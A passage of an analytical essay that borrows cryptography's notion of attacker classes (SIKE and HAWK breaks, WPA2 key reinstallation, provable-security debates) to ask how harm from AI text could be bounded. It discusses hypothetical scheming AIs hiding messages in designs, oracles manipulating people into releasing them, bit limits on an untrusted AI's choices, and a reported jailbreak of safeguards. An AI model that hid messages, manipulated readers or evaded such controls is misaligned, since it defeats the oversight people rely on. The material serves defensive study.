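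If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back, the baseline will repeat it too, so the guarantee doesn't prevent that. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable because nobody would blame a word processor for copying and pasting. Dangerous knowledge is harder to isolate than a poem. Thousands of documents describe what happens when bleach meets ammonia, so a model trained without one of them would still learn it from the others.

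A baseline can also be useful because it is narrow. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) train a small language model on a single subject, such as medical questions. A large model drafts each reply, and their system divides the probability of that reply under the large model by its probability under the small one. If the ratio is too high for a reply of that length, the system discards the draft and tries again, and after a fixed number of failures it declines to answer. The small model isn't given the user's prompt, so no prompt can influence it. Emde and colleagues can therefore put an upper limit on the probability of any particular off-topic reply, whatever the user types. A stricter threshold lowers that limit but also makes the system reject more good replies. On-topic replies can still be harmful, since a medical chatbot may discuss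 lethal doses.

These bounds apply to one reply at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' definition for every prompt and still let a user reconstruct its entire training data by asking many questions, because each answer may leak a little. Cohen's own definition covers the whole interaction and allows for users who know anything, including the protected works. It protects only *blameless* users, meaning those who would copy a protected work with probability at most β if the model had been trained without that work.

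Suppose the developer trains the model with differential privacy, and each protected work is the source of at most one item in the training data. Cohen proves that a blameless user's probability of copying is at most about exp(ε) × β × *N*, where *N* is the number of protected works that the data draw on. This result combines a class of readers with a relative guarantee to get an absolute one. Users who would rarely copy with the baseline will rarely copy with the real model. The equivalent for harm would be a class of readers who would rarely do harm after consulting the baseline.

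Even then, the bound on the risk of copying may exceed 100 per cent, in which case it rules nothing out. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could keep β down to about one in a million or one in a billion. If ε is 5 and the data draw on 200,000 protected works, the bound is about 3 per cent when β is one in a billion, but nearly 3,000 per cent when β is one in a million.

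## What justifies a restricted class, and what happens when it fails?

Cryptographers can rarely prove that the limit on their attackers holds. They come to trust it by stating it exactly, inviting anyone to refute it, watching many capable people fail, and choosing keys much longer than the best known attack can break. Nobody has a comparable way to test Cohen's conjecture about how rarely a conscientious user would copy a protected work.

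Even well-tested limits sometimes fail. A problem everyone thought was hard may turn out to be easy, or the attacker may do something the model leaves out.

### Assumptions that anyone can refute

Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), describes a cryptographer called Alice who has designed a new way to sign messages. Her colleague Bob asks what assumption its security rests on. Alice answers that nobody can produce a new signature even after seeing many genuine ones. This assumption is hardly different from the claim that the scheme is secure, so Bob would learn almost nothing from a proof based on it.

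Naor proposes judging assumptions by how easily someone could show them to be false. Each assumption must be stated with exact numbers. For example, the assumption that factoring is hard becomes the claim that no program running for at most *t* steps can factor a random product of two *n*-bit primes with probability greater than ε. Anyone who doubts this can try to factor a published product, and can prove success by multiplying the two primes.

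Publishing a single product might not expose a partial break. If ε is one in a million and somebody can factor two products in a million, the assumption is false, but that person will almost certainly fail on one random product. Naor's solution is to publish a short rule that millions of products satisfy and let the challenger factor any one of them. Checking the answer still takes only a multiplication, a test that both factors are prime, and a test that the product satisfies the rule.

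Other assumptions are harder to refute in public:

| Assumption | What a refutation would take | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Two primes that anyone can multiply | Efficiently falsifiable |
| Undoing RSA encryption is hard | An answer to one problem on a list of about 1/ε | Falsifiable |
| Finding new pairs of RSA inputs whose outputs differ by a set amount is hard, even after seeing many examples | A program that a judge runs about 1/ε times | Somewhat falsifiable |
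| Anyone who produces a certain pair of numbers must know the exponent behind them | No known method | None of these |

RSA is a public-key system based on products of two large primes. A list of 1/ε problems is manageable if ε is one in a million, but nobody could write one out if ε were 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The assumption in the last row is hard to refute for another reason. One would have to show that a program produces the pair and that no other program could extract the exponent from that program. Claims about readers often have this form. If a clinic says its leaflet never turns an innocent person into a poisoner, a poisoning doesn't refute the claim, because the poisoner may already have had the idea.

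According to Naor, a security proof is interesting if it starts from an assumption that is easy to test and derives a property that is hard to test. Nobody can check directly that no eavesdropper learns anything from the clinic's records, since a successful eavesdropper would keep quiet. But people have publicly tested the difficulty of factoring since 1991, when RSA Laboratories published a list of products to factor and offered prizes. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number from the list, using computing time equivalent to about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

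Results like this help cryptographers set a safety margin. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long rated the work needed to break a 1024-bit RSA key at about 2⁸⁰ operations and a 2048-bit key at about 2¹¹², so doubling the key length multiplies the work by about four billion. The margin protects against gradual improvements in attacks, but not against a method that makes the whole problem easy.

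### SIKE falls in an hour

Such a method appeared in July 2022, against SIKE, a system that let two computers agree on a secret key over an open network. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, because a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and most other public-key systems now in use. Each side took a secret walk through an enormous network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and published the curve where the walk ended. It also published where the walk had sent certain agreed points, which the other side needed to compute the same key. SIKE was secure only if nobody could reconstruct the walk from this information.

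The underlying idea dated from 2011, and for eleven years the best known attacks were too slow to be practical. On 5 July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in its competition for new standards. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. It exploited the extra points using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The attack also broke the largest version in about 21 hours, although its longer keys were supposed to make it vastly harder to break than the smallest.

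So eleven years of failed attacks were weaker evidence than they seemed, partly because few of SIKE's attackers knew the relevant branch of geometry. But the failure was public and beyond dispute, since anyone could download the program and watch it recover keys. It also did little damage. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker who recorded that traffic would have to break both.

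### What AI has broken so far

AI systems now find weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, which its designers had submitted to NIST. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found a hidden symmetry in about 60 hours of mostly independent work. For the smallest test version, the attack reduced the number of operations needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, so a single server could do it in a few hours. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

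The other attack works on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, but not on full AES. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds.

These two results differ in how easily outsiders can check them. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that attackers can hand over the code for a full break like the one on HAWK, and anyone can see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up of an attack that is still impractical to run is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert may still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

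In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the computation needed to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor such keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, adds that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the computation fell by a factor of 3.5 and that a single forgery takes four billion requests. A device that answered a thousand requests a second would need about 46 days to answer them. NIST had told US agencies to stop signing with such short keys by the end of 2013, so the work weakened a key length that cryptographers had already abandoned.

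Later that month, Anthropic published quantum algorithms that attack *lattice* problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. This was more awkward, because NIST's main post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM, rest on lattices. Browsers, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM to agree on keys. The algorithms exploit the structure that makes these lattices efficient, but they work only when a number called the degree is extremely large. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standardised lattice schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1024. The attack doesn't work at those sizes, and Ryan advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now, since a hasty change is more likely to expose their data. He also thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys, because somebody may improve the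 attack.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, working on its own, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws are mathematical, have nothing to do with the lattice papers, and leave NIST's post-quantum standards unaffected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods.

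They also didn't name the algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, points out that nobody has said whether the discoveries break any standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects his comments along with confirmation from British officials that the discovery is real. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

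The episode shows a gap in the case for falsifiable assumptions, because whoever finds a break can prove it publicly but may have good reasons not to. If the weakness were a fast way to factor, for instance, the companies could convince everyone by publishing the factors of an unsolved challenge number, without revealing their method. But attackers would then know to look for a fast factoring method. A spy agency with the same discovery would have an even stronger reason to keep it secret.

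### Moving to new assumptions

Governments and companies had planned for years to replace RSA and elliptic curves because of quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new standards rest on different mathematics, so switching to them also protects against the undisclosed weaknesses. Both companies now intend to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

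On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their own move. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other federal bodies nonetheless denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the government's advice on the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

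Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) schedules one part of the change for 15 March 2027, when Chrome will stop trusting website certificates that depend on an authority's key for P-256, a common elliptic-curve signature system. Visitors to a site that still uses such a certificate will see a full-page warning. Google mentions "increased urgency" but doesn't link the decision to the AI discoveries.

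Google also recommends agreeing on keys with a *hybrid* of an elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. The traffic may therefore stay secret if the lattice attack improves, or if the undisclosed weakness turns out to concern elliptic curves. The same precaution limited the damage when SIKE was broken.

### Attackers who step outside the model

An assumption can also remain true while the system fails. Many computers once decrypted RSA messages by working through the bits of the private key in order. They squared a number for every bit and did an extra multiplication if the bit was 1. A 1 therefore took longer than a 0, so somebody who could watch the chip's power use could read off the key without factoring anything.

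Such a leak is called a *side channel*. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that an attacker could recover keys by measuring how long a device took to answer many different messages. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a private key from a web server over a local network. These attacks didn't contradict the security proofs, which cover only attackers who see messages and ciphertexts, not response times.

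Programmers can close this leak by writing code that does the same operations whatever the key is. Cryptographers have also designed schemes that stay secure even if the attacker learns a limited amount about the key. These schemes bring side channels into the model, but they require a new assumption about how much a device leaks, which is harder to check than the length of a key.

The best-known case of a protocol that failed outside its proof is WPA2, which protected most of the world's wireless networks in 2017. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. Changhua He and colleagues proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm who the other is. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack that breaks neither property:

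1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
3. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.

The phone uses the key and the counter to generate the stream of bits that encrypts each packet. After the reset, it reuses the same streams, which is like using a one-time pad twice. If the two packets are 1010 and 0110 and the stream is 1001, the ciphertexts are 0011 and 1111. Adding the ciphertexts bit by bit, without carrying, cancels out the stream and gives 1100, the same sum as the two packets. An attacker who knows one packet, perhaps because it contains a public web page, can work out the other.

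The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem is still correct, but it didn't cover when a device installs the key or what happens to the counter. As with Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the repair was small. Manufacturers changed their software so that a device wouldn't reset the counter when it received the same key again, and updated devices could still work with old ones. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to prove the repaired protocol secure in a model that included the counters.

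### Does "provable security" promise too much?

Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and his fellow mathematician Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that cryptographers put too much faith in such proofs. They object to the phrase "provable security" because it suggests a certainty that a theorem about a simplified attacker can't give. WPA2 is an example of the kind of problem they describe.

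Published proofs are sometimes wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, and people relied on its security proof while it became an industry standard. About seven years later Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Other cryptographers found a different proof that works for RSA, but it gives a weaker numerical guarantee.

Koblitz and Menezes's most technical complaint is that some security proofs give weak numerical guarantees. Suppose a reduction has to run the attacker 2⁴⁰ times to solve the hard problem. If the best solution to the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the theorem excludes only attackers who need fewer than 2⁸⁸. At 2⁶⁰ steps a second, 2⁸⁸ steps take about eight and a half years, compared with nine trillion years for the full 2¹²⁸. An attack that fast may not exist, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Cryptography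 can also produce empty bounds. Koblitz and Menezes examined one well-known generator of random-looking bits and found that, at the recommended sizes, its theorem covered only attackers who ran for less than a single step.

Some theoretical cryptographers replied to the criticism, though they thought it too obviously wrong to need an answer. They said that a theorem establishes what it states, and that people who read more into it have made their own mistake. Cryptographers found the gap in the OAEP proof by checking it, which they couldn't have done with an informal argument. Concrete security exists to measure how much a reduction loses. A designer who gives up proofs has little evidence of security except having failed to find an attack.

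Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, takes a middle position. He observes that anyone who breaks one assumption or system can reduce trust in any other, which the usual reading of security proofs overlooks. Something similar happened in the week before the December announcement, when rumours about an unnamed weakness cast doubt on nearly everything in use. Wikström still considers the method sound if people choose their assumptions carefully. He recommends open standardisation and *combiners*, which join several schemes so that the result is secure if any one of them is. Chrome's hybrid is an example.

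The critics seem right about how people read the proofs, since the 2005 theorem on WPA2 gave many people more confidence than it justified. But the defenders also seem right about what the proofs are for. Because the theorem stated exactly what it covered, Cremers and colleagues could see what was missing and add it. People would likely be just as overconfident in a proof that AI text was safe for some class of readers, and its users would need an equally exact account of who was outside the class.

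### Six tests for a proposed class

The successes and failures of cryptography suggest six tests for any class of attackers or readers:

1. Somebody can measure the limit that defines it.
2. If the limit fails, the failure will show publicly.
3. The guarantee holds against strategies that nobody has thought of.
4. It survives repeated use and technical progress.
5. It leaves room for a useful system.
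6. People can repair the system when the limit fails.

Cryptographers can measure key length and estimate how many operations, years or dollars an attack would take. Measurement is weakest for side channels, because no one can list everything a device leaks through its timing, power use, heat and sound.

Some failures in cryptography have been public, while others have been kept secret. SIKE and HAWK failed publicly, and anyone could check the result. But researchers at IBM discovered *differential cryptanalysis*, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academic cryptographers didn't discover it independently until the late 1980s. Outsiders are in a similar position with the weaknesses announced in December 2026, except that this time they know something has been discovered.

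Reductions are most valuable against unforeseen strategies because nobody has to foresee the attack, whereas *k*-anonymity required the data holder to do so. But a reduction moves all the uncertainty into one mathematical problem, and nobody can rule out an unforeseen solution to it, such as the one Castryck and Decru found for SIKE.

Sending many messages adds little risk. If each message gives the attacker an advantage of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a trillion messages give at most about 2⁻⁶⁰, or one in a billion billion. Faster hardware adds little risk too. If computers doubled in speed every two years for forty years, the search that now takes nine trillion years would still take nine million. Progress in mathematics is much less predictable, and AI has made it faster. Such progress matters for a medical record that has to stay secret for the patient's lifetime.

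Cryptography passes the usefulness test more clearly than any of the others, because ruling out attackers who can search 2¹²⁸ keys doesn't rule out anything the clinic's doctor wants to do.

Engineers can also usually repair it if they have designed their systems to swap one algorithm for another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness, ahead of faith in any single algorithm. Replacing a cipher across the internet still takes years, and some old devices never receive an update. A new cipher also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they have the means. If the clinic sent a record last year with a method that later fails, changing the method won't make that record secret again.

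## Could the limit be enforced from outside instead of assumed about the mind?

The limit can be partly enforced from outside. Engineers can restrict how much choice an AI has in what it answers, what the reader's equipment will do afterwards, and who receives an answer. Each restriction blocks some harms without requiring a theory of psychology. But only the first does much to prevent manipulation, and it leaves almost no room for conversation.

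### One bit of choice

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a way to limit the messages an untrusted AI could hide in an engineering design. The AI would have to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. It could then only give the solution or decline to answer, which leaves it one bit of choice however long the solution is.

Suppose engineers ask an AI for the prime factors of a large number in ascending order. Every number has only one such list, so the AI can't hide a message in a correct answer. But if they ask for a bridge, thousands of designs would carry the load, and the AI could choose one whose rivets encode a message. For such tasks, Ammann would settle for an upper limit on the *entropy* of the choice, a measure of how much freedom the AI has. If eight designs qualify, the choice carries at most three bits, since 2³ = 8.

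Ammann's limit restricts what a scheming AI can add to an answer, so it helps most when the AI is the attacker. It does nothing about a correct answer that is dangerous in itself. The solvent's boiling point has only one correct value, but knowing it could still help someone make a poison. One sceptic in the comments also asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work has solutions that anyone could prove correct and unique.

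Another commenter turned the idea into a claim about people, that an attack of fewer than *N* bits can't do anyone psychological harm. If each use of the AI conveys one bit, a person is safe for *N* uses. The commenter pointed out that *N* must depend on time, because a thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year. Extra bits could also leak out if the AI answered some questions faster than others, and nobody knows what *N* is. The commenter suggested, presumably as a joke, finding out with volunteers whom the experimenters would afterwards kill or freeze. Real experimenters would also have to decide what to do with anyone they had manipulated.

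### Oracles with a short list of answers

An *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. As a worst case, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it. A *low-bandwidth oracle* may choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and keep every answer shorter than that.

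Answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each oracle picks from 32 safe messages, but the pair can produce any of 1,024 combinations that nobody has approved. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify the first half before asking for the second. They would also reward an oracle only for its next answer, so it has no reason to spread a dangerous message over many turns.

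Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, changes how the AI is rewarded and doesn't limit the length of its answers. Occasionally a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

One experiment tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the outcome, so a company that would earn 6 without a published prediction would earn 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from rounds in which its prediction was hidden, and it came to predict correctly what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction. The design replaces an assumption about readers with an assumption that the AI pursues only the reward from those hidden rounds.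 It also works only for questions that a machine can score later, and it doesn't stop anyone from misusing an accurate answer.

### How much worse is the worst message?

We can calculate how much protection a short list gives. Suppose the AI can send any of *M* messages, and let *h*ᵢ be the probability of harm after message *i*. If a random-number generator picked the message instead, with every message equally likely, the average probability of harm would be:

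*a* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₘ) / *M*, where *m* = *M*

None of these probabilities is negative, so the largest can't be greater than their sum, which is *M* × *a*. Therefore:

P(harm | worst message) ≤ *M* × *a*

Ten yes-or-no answers make 1,024 possible messages. If random answers lead to harm one time in a million, the worst possible answers lead to harm at most 1,024 times in a million, or about 0.1 per cent. This is true even if the AI knows its readers perfectly and chooses the worst message for each of them.

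The bound allows for very strange readers, as long as they are rare and few messages trigger them. Suppose one person in a thousand would do something terrible after one particular message out of the 1,024, and nothing after the others. A random message would then trigger harm about once in a million times, and an AI that knows the trigger could raise this to once in a thousand. Readers like this made the earlier bound, which covered every possible reader, useless.

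The bound's only assumption about readers is that random messages seldom lead them to do harm. Researchers could test this by showing people random messages and counting how often harm follows. If three million independent trials produced no harm, they could be 95 per cent confident that the average rate of harm was below one in a million.

Harm that would have happened anyway also counts towards the average. If one reader in 10,000 does harm whatever they read, the bound for ten answers rises above 10 per cent, although the messages make no difference. Subtracting the background rate doesn't solve this, because messages that prevent harm would cancel out messages that cause it in the average.

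Random answers to some questions are dangerous. If people ask whether they can safely mix bleach and ammonia, a coin toss tells half of them that they can. If a fifth of that half get hurt, the average injury rate across everyone who asks is 10 per cent, and the bound for the worse of the two answers is 20 per cent. That bound is exactly right, but it isn't reassuring, because a single wrong bit can lead somebody to poison themselves.

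The bound soon becomes useless as messages get longer. A 300-word reply has about 1,800 characters. If we assume that English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of each word from what came before, there are about 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible replies, a number with 542 digits. If the average harm is one in a million, the bound passes 100 per cent at 20 bits, which is three or four words. No experiment could show that the average was low enough to give a useful bound for the whole reply.

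### Choosing between drafts

This bound depends on how many options the AI has, so a reply can be long if something else writes it. Suppose a weaker model that the developers trust writes eight drafts, and a powerful untrusted AI only picks one. The probability of harm is then at most eight times the average for a single draft from the trusted model.

Benefits can still grow a great deal because they are already common. If each draft has an independent 40 per cent chance of containing the right remedy, at least one of the eight contains it 98 per cent of the time. An AI that can recognise the right remedy could therefore more than double the success rate, while the chance of a one-in-a-million harm rises to at most eight in a million. This limit is much better than keeping the AI within a few per cent of a baseline, which restricts help almost as tightly as harm.

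*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a related method called *quantilization*, in which an AI picks at random from a set of good enough options instead of searching for the best one. Someone who takes a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple will probably be fine, but someone who searches hard enough for an extreme apple may pick the rotten one. It is hard to find a set of options that deserves this trust. A designer can also keep making the AI more selective and see its performance improve, until it suddenly fails. The scheme with eight drafts has the same weakness, since developers need to know how often the trusted model's replies cause harm.

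### Showing each person a small piece

In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses a similar measure for attacks on people. An attack is a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating honestly, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Christiano imagines a well-meaning person who generates questions at random. A question's complexity is the number of bits of selection needed to get it from this process, so a question that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits.

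Christiano would feel "pretty safe" assuming that 100 million random questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack on a careful person, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He isn't sure where between those figures attacks would start to appear. He thinks researchers could test the lower figure. Ten people who each wrote a question every thirty seconds would produce about two million a year. If they deliberately looked for attacks, he suspects they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. A year's work would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random questions.

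Christiano's plan is to break a large question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack and give each piece to a different person. Nobody reads the whole question, so nobody sees an argument complicated enough to corrupt them. But some tasks don't divide well. If no translator is allowed to see an entire French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough division the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano later concluded that this way of dividing questions can't work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

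His estimate of 100 million is also for a particular kind of reader, a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues have briefed on every danger they can think of. Most chatbot users have had no such briefing, and they want to read the whole answer.

### Gates between the reader and the harm

Instead of limiting the text, engineers can put a gate on something the reader would have to do later. Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences works like this. A machine that makes only what is on the list will reject a dangerous virus whatever its user has read, believes or wants. For every reader and every text:

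P(harm using the machine | text) ≤ P(it makes something off the list) + P(something on the list causes harm)

Engineers can work on the first term and biologists on the second, and neither group has to predict what people will do after reading. Like the Dolev–Yao rules, this limit restricts which moves are possible. For the most secure infrastructure, Omohundro would count any agent that obeys the laws of physics as a possible attacker.

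Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a check at each stage of an attack. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, spread it with drones, and publicise the attack with social media bots. The design software would instead release only designs provably safe for humans. The DNA machine and the drones would need a safety proof to operate, and the bots would have to prove they were human.

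A simple gate can check the work of a very clever AI, because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The AI would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gate would block any action whose proof failed. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a program of only 300 lines that can check proofs in any branch of mathematics.

The gate has to examine the action itself. The lock on the laboratory's poison cupboard is also a gate, but it checks only whether somebody knows the code, and a truthful answer about a boiling point was enough to reveal the code. An AI could get a forbidden sequence onto the biosafety board's approved list only by persuading the board.

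People can also attack the machine. Omohundro describes Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. Correct software can still fail this way because the proof didn't cover the physics of the memory chip. He and Tegmark propose hardware that senses tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys. Ammann quotes another critic, who asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication could tie a proof to a particular device, but concedes that people would still need to trust the hardware.

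These gates are mostly proposals. Omohundro declined a commenter's offer to bet against some of the projects on his list, explaining that he was arguing that they should happen, not that they would.

A list of permitted sequences also hinders research, since a new medicine may need a sequence that nobody has approved. Ammann sketches a more flexible gate, based on her test for proteins that let a virus into human cells. The gate would also cover any sequence that somebody could produce through further lab work. The machine would refuse to make a sequence that failed the test unless scientists had an antibody that neutralised the resulting protein. She acknowledges that this is beyond current capabilities.

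Gates are most effective where causing harm requires one of a few specialised machines. They do little about bleach, kitchen knives or a man waiting for his former partner at a bus stop. They also don't protect readers from the text itself. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking their medication, they can do so without using any of those machines.

### Something like a key

The leaflet was hard to certify because everyone who could read it could also misuse it. A developer can change this by giving some answers only to users who have verified their identity. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a filter that looks only at the text will inevitably refuse some legitimate users and answer some malicious ones, because the same virology question may come from a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. A filter may also consider the user's explanation,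 but a terrorist can claim to be a vaccine researcher. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful question into ordinary ones that a filter couldn't refuse without also refusing students.

Wybitul would sort answers into categories. Most would be open to everyone, while those on subjects such as advanced bioengineering would require a confirmed affiliation with an institution. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. He suggests recognising the restricted subjects by training the model so that its specialist knowledge of virology sits in a small separate module. When the module switches on, the system would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they are missing. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large language model.

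Anthropic already sells a version of this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products it released on 9 November are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes.

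Fable's safeguards seem to hinder ordinary users only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable solved 74.6 per cent of the scientific research tasks in a test, and Mythos solved 75.3 per cent. The difference comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

To a reader without credentials, a refusal is a little like a ciphertext. If Fable refuses two dangerous questions in the same words, the reader learns nothing about either answer and can't act on it. This holds for any reader, but only if the safeguards recognise the question as dangerous, whereas a cipher hides every message without having to classify it first.

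An external safeguard can make mistakes. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one technique for bypassing the safeguards led to US export controls, and that a new classifier now blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. If 1 per cent of independent attempts succeeded, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Cryptographers would not accept odds anywhere near that. But every attempt on Fable goes through a service that Anthropic can monitor and change, whereas an attacker can work on a stolen ciphertext in private for years.

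A credential and a key also guarantee different things. An encryption proof is only about secrecy, so it can leave out the doctor, but a limit on harm has to account for the verified user, who may be dishonest, careless or working for somebody who is. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the company grants access to an organisation, which then assigns it to a group of its own people. The check therefore establishes where somebody works, and the employer has to judge whether that person can be trusted with the access.

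Anthropic adds two further precautions. Its *Real time cyber safeguards* describes three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, so a company that tests its own defences need not get full access. By default, customers who use Mythos must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may deter or expose a dishonest employee. Some cybersecurity customers who already had an exemption from this rule can keep it for now.

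Wybitul acknowledges that verification requires people to give up some privacy and makes access unequal. An independent researcher in a poor country may have better reasons to request access than an employee of a large company, but be less likely to get it.

### How the three limits do on the six tests

The tests drawn from cryptography give each limit a different pattern of strengths:

| Test | Few options | Gate on an action | Verified access |
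|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody measure it? | Yes, apart from leaks through timing | Yes, against a fixed list | Identity, but not intentions |
| Does failure show publicly? | Rarely | Sometimes | Often for jailbreaks, rarely for insiders |
| Does it cover unforeseen strategies? | Yes | Yes, for attacks that use the gate | Only if the safeguards recognise them |
| Does it survive repeated use and progress? | Badly | Yes, until people can avoid the gate | Partly |
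| Is the system still useful? | For choosing from a list | Yes, at some cost to research | Yes |
| Can people repair it? | For future messages | Yes, but old machines remain | Yes, often quickly |

Repeated use is the main weakness of short answers, because each additional yes-or-no answer doubles the factor by which harm can rise. Someone who asks one such question a day uses up the 20 bits in less than three weeks. More capable AI doesn't make the bound worse, since the bound already assumes the worst possible choice.

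Progress weakens gates differently. If a DNA machine becomes cheap enough to build at home, its owner can leave out the gate. The proof about approved machines will still be correct, but it won't cover the homemade one. Verified access has a similar problem when another company releases an equally capable model without restrictions.

Failures are hardest to detect when the reader is the victim, because someone manipulated by a message may sincerely call it helpful. By contrast, a laboratory that finds a forbidden sequence has physical evidence, and a jailbreak is easy to demonstrate to the company whose safeguards it defeats.

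Developers can combine the limits. A verified laboratory might let an AI choose one of eight designs, then send that design to a machine that checks it against its own list. The machine's list would still restrict a malicious employee, and a scheming AI would have only three bits of choice.

The combination gives much less protection to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and gradually becomes convinced that their family is plotting against them. A year of conversation contains far more than 20 bits. The person needs no special equipment to cut the family off, and the developer can't learn from proof of identity how the person will interpret what they read.

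## Could readers be limited by how people reason?

One assumption about how people reason does limit how often a text can mislead them. If readers update their beliefs by the rules of probability and know how the AI chose its words, they will rarely act on a false claim they initially thought unlikely, whatever the text says. Real people break both conditions, and some common reasoning mistakes remove the limit altogether. Trials of AI persuasion have measured how far opinions move on average, not how far they can move.

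### A reader who follows Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose a chatbot is trying to make a patient stop taking their medication. The patient thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the medication is harming them, and would stop if their estimate reached 50 per cent.

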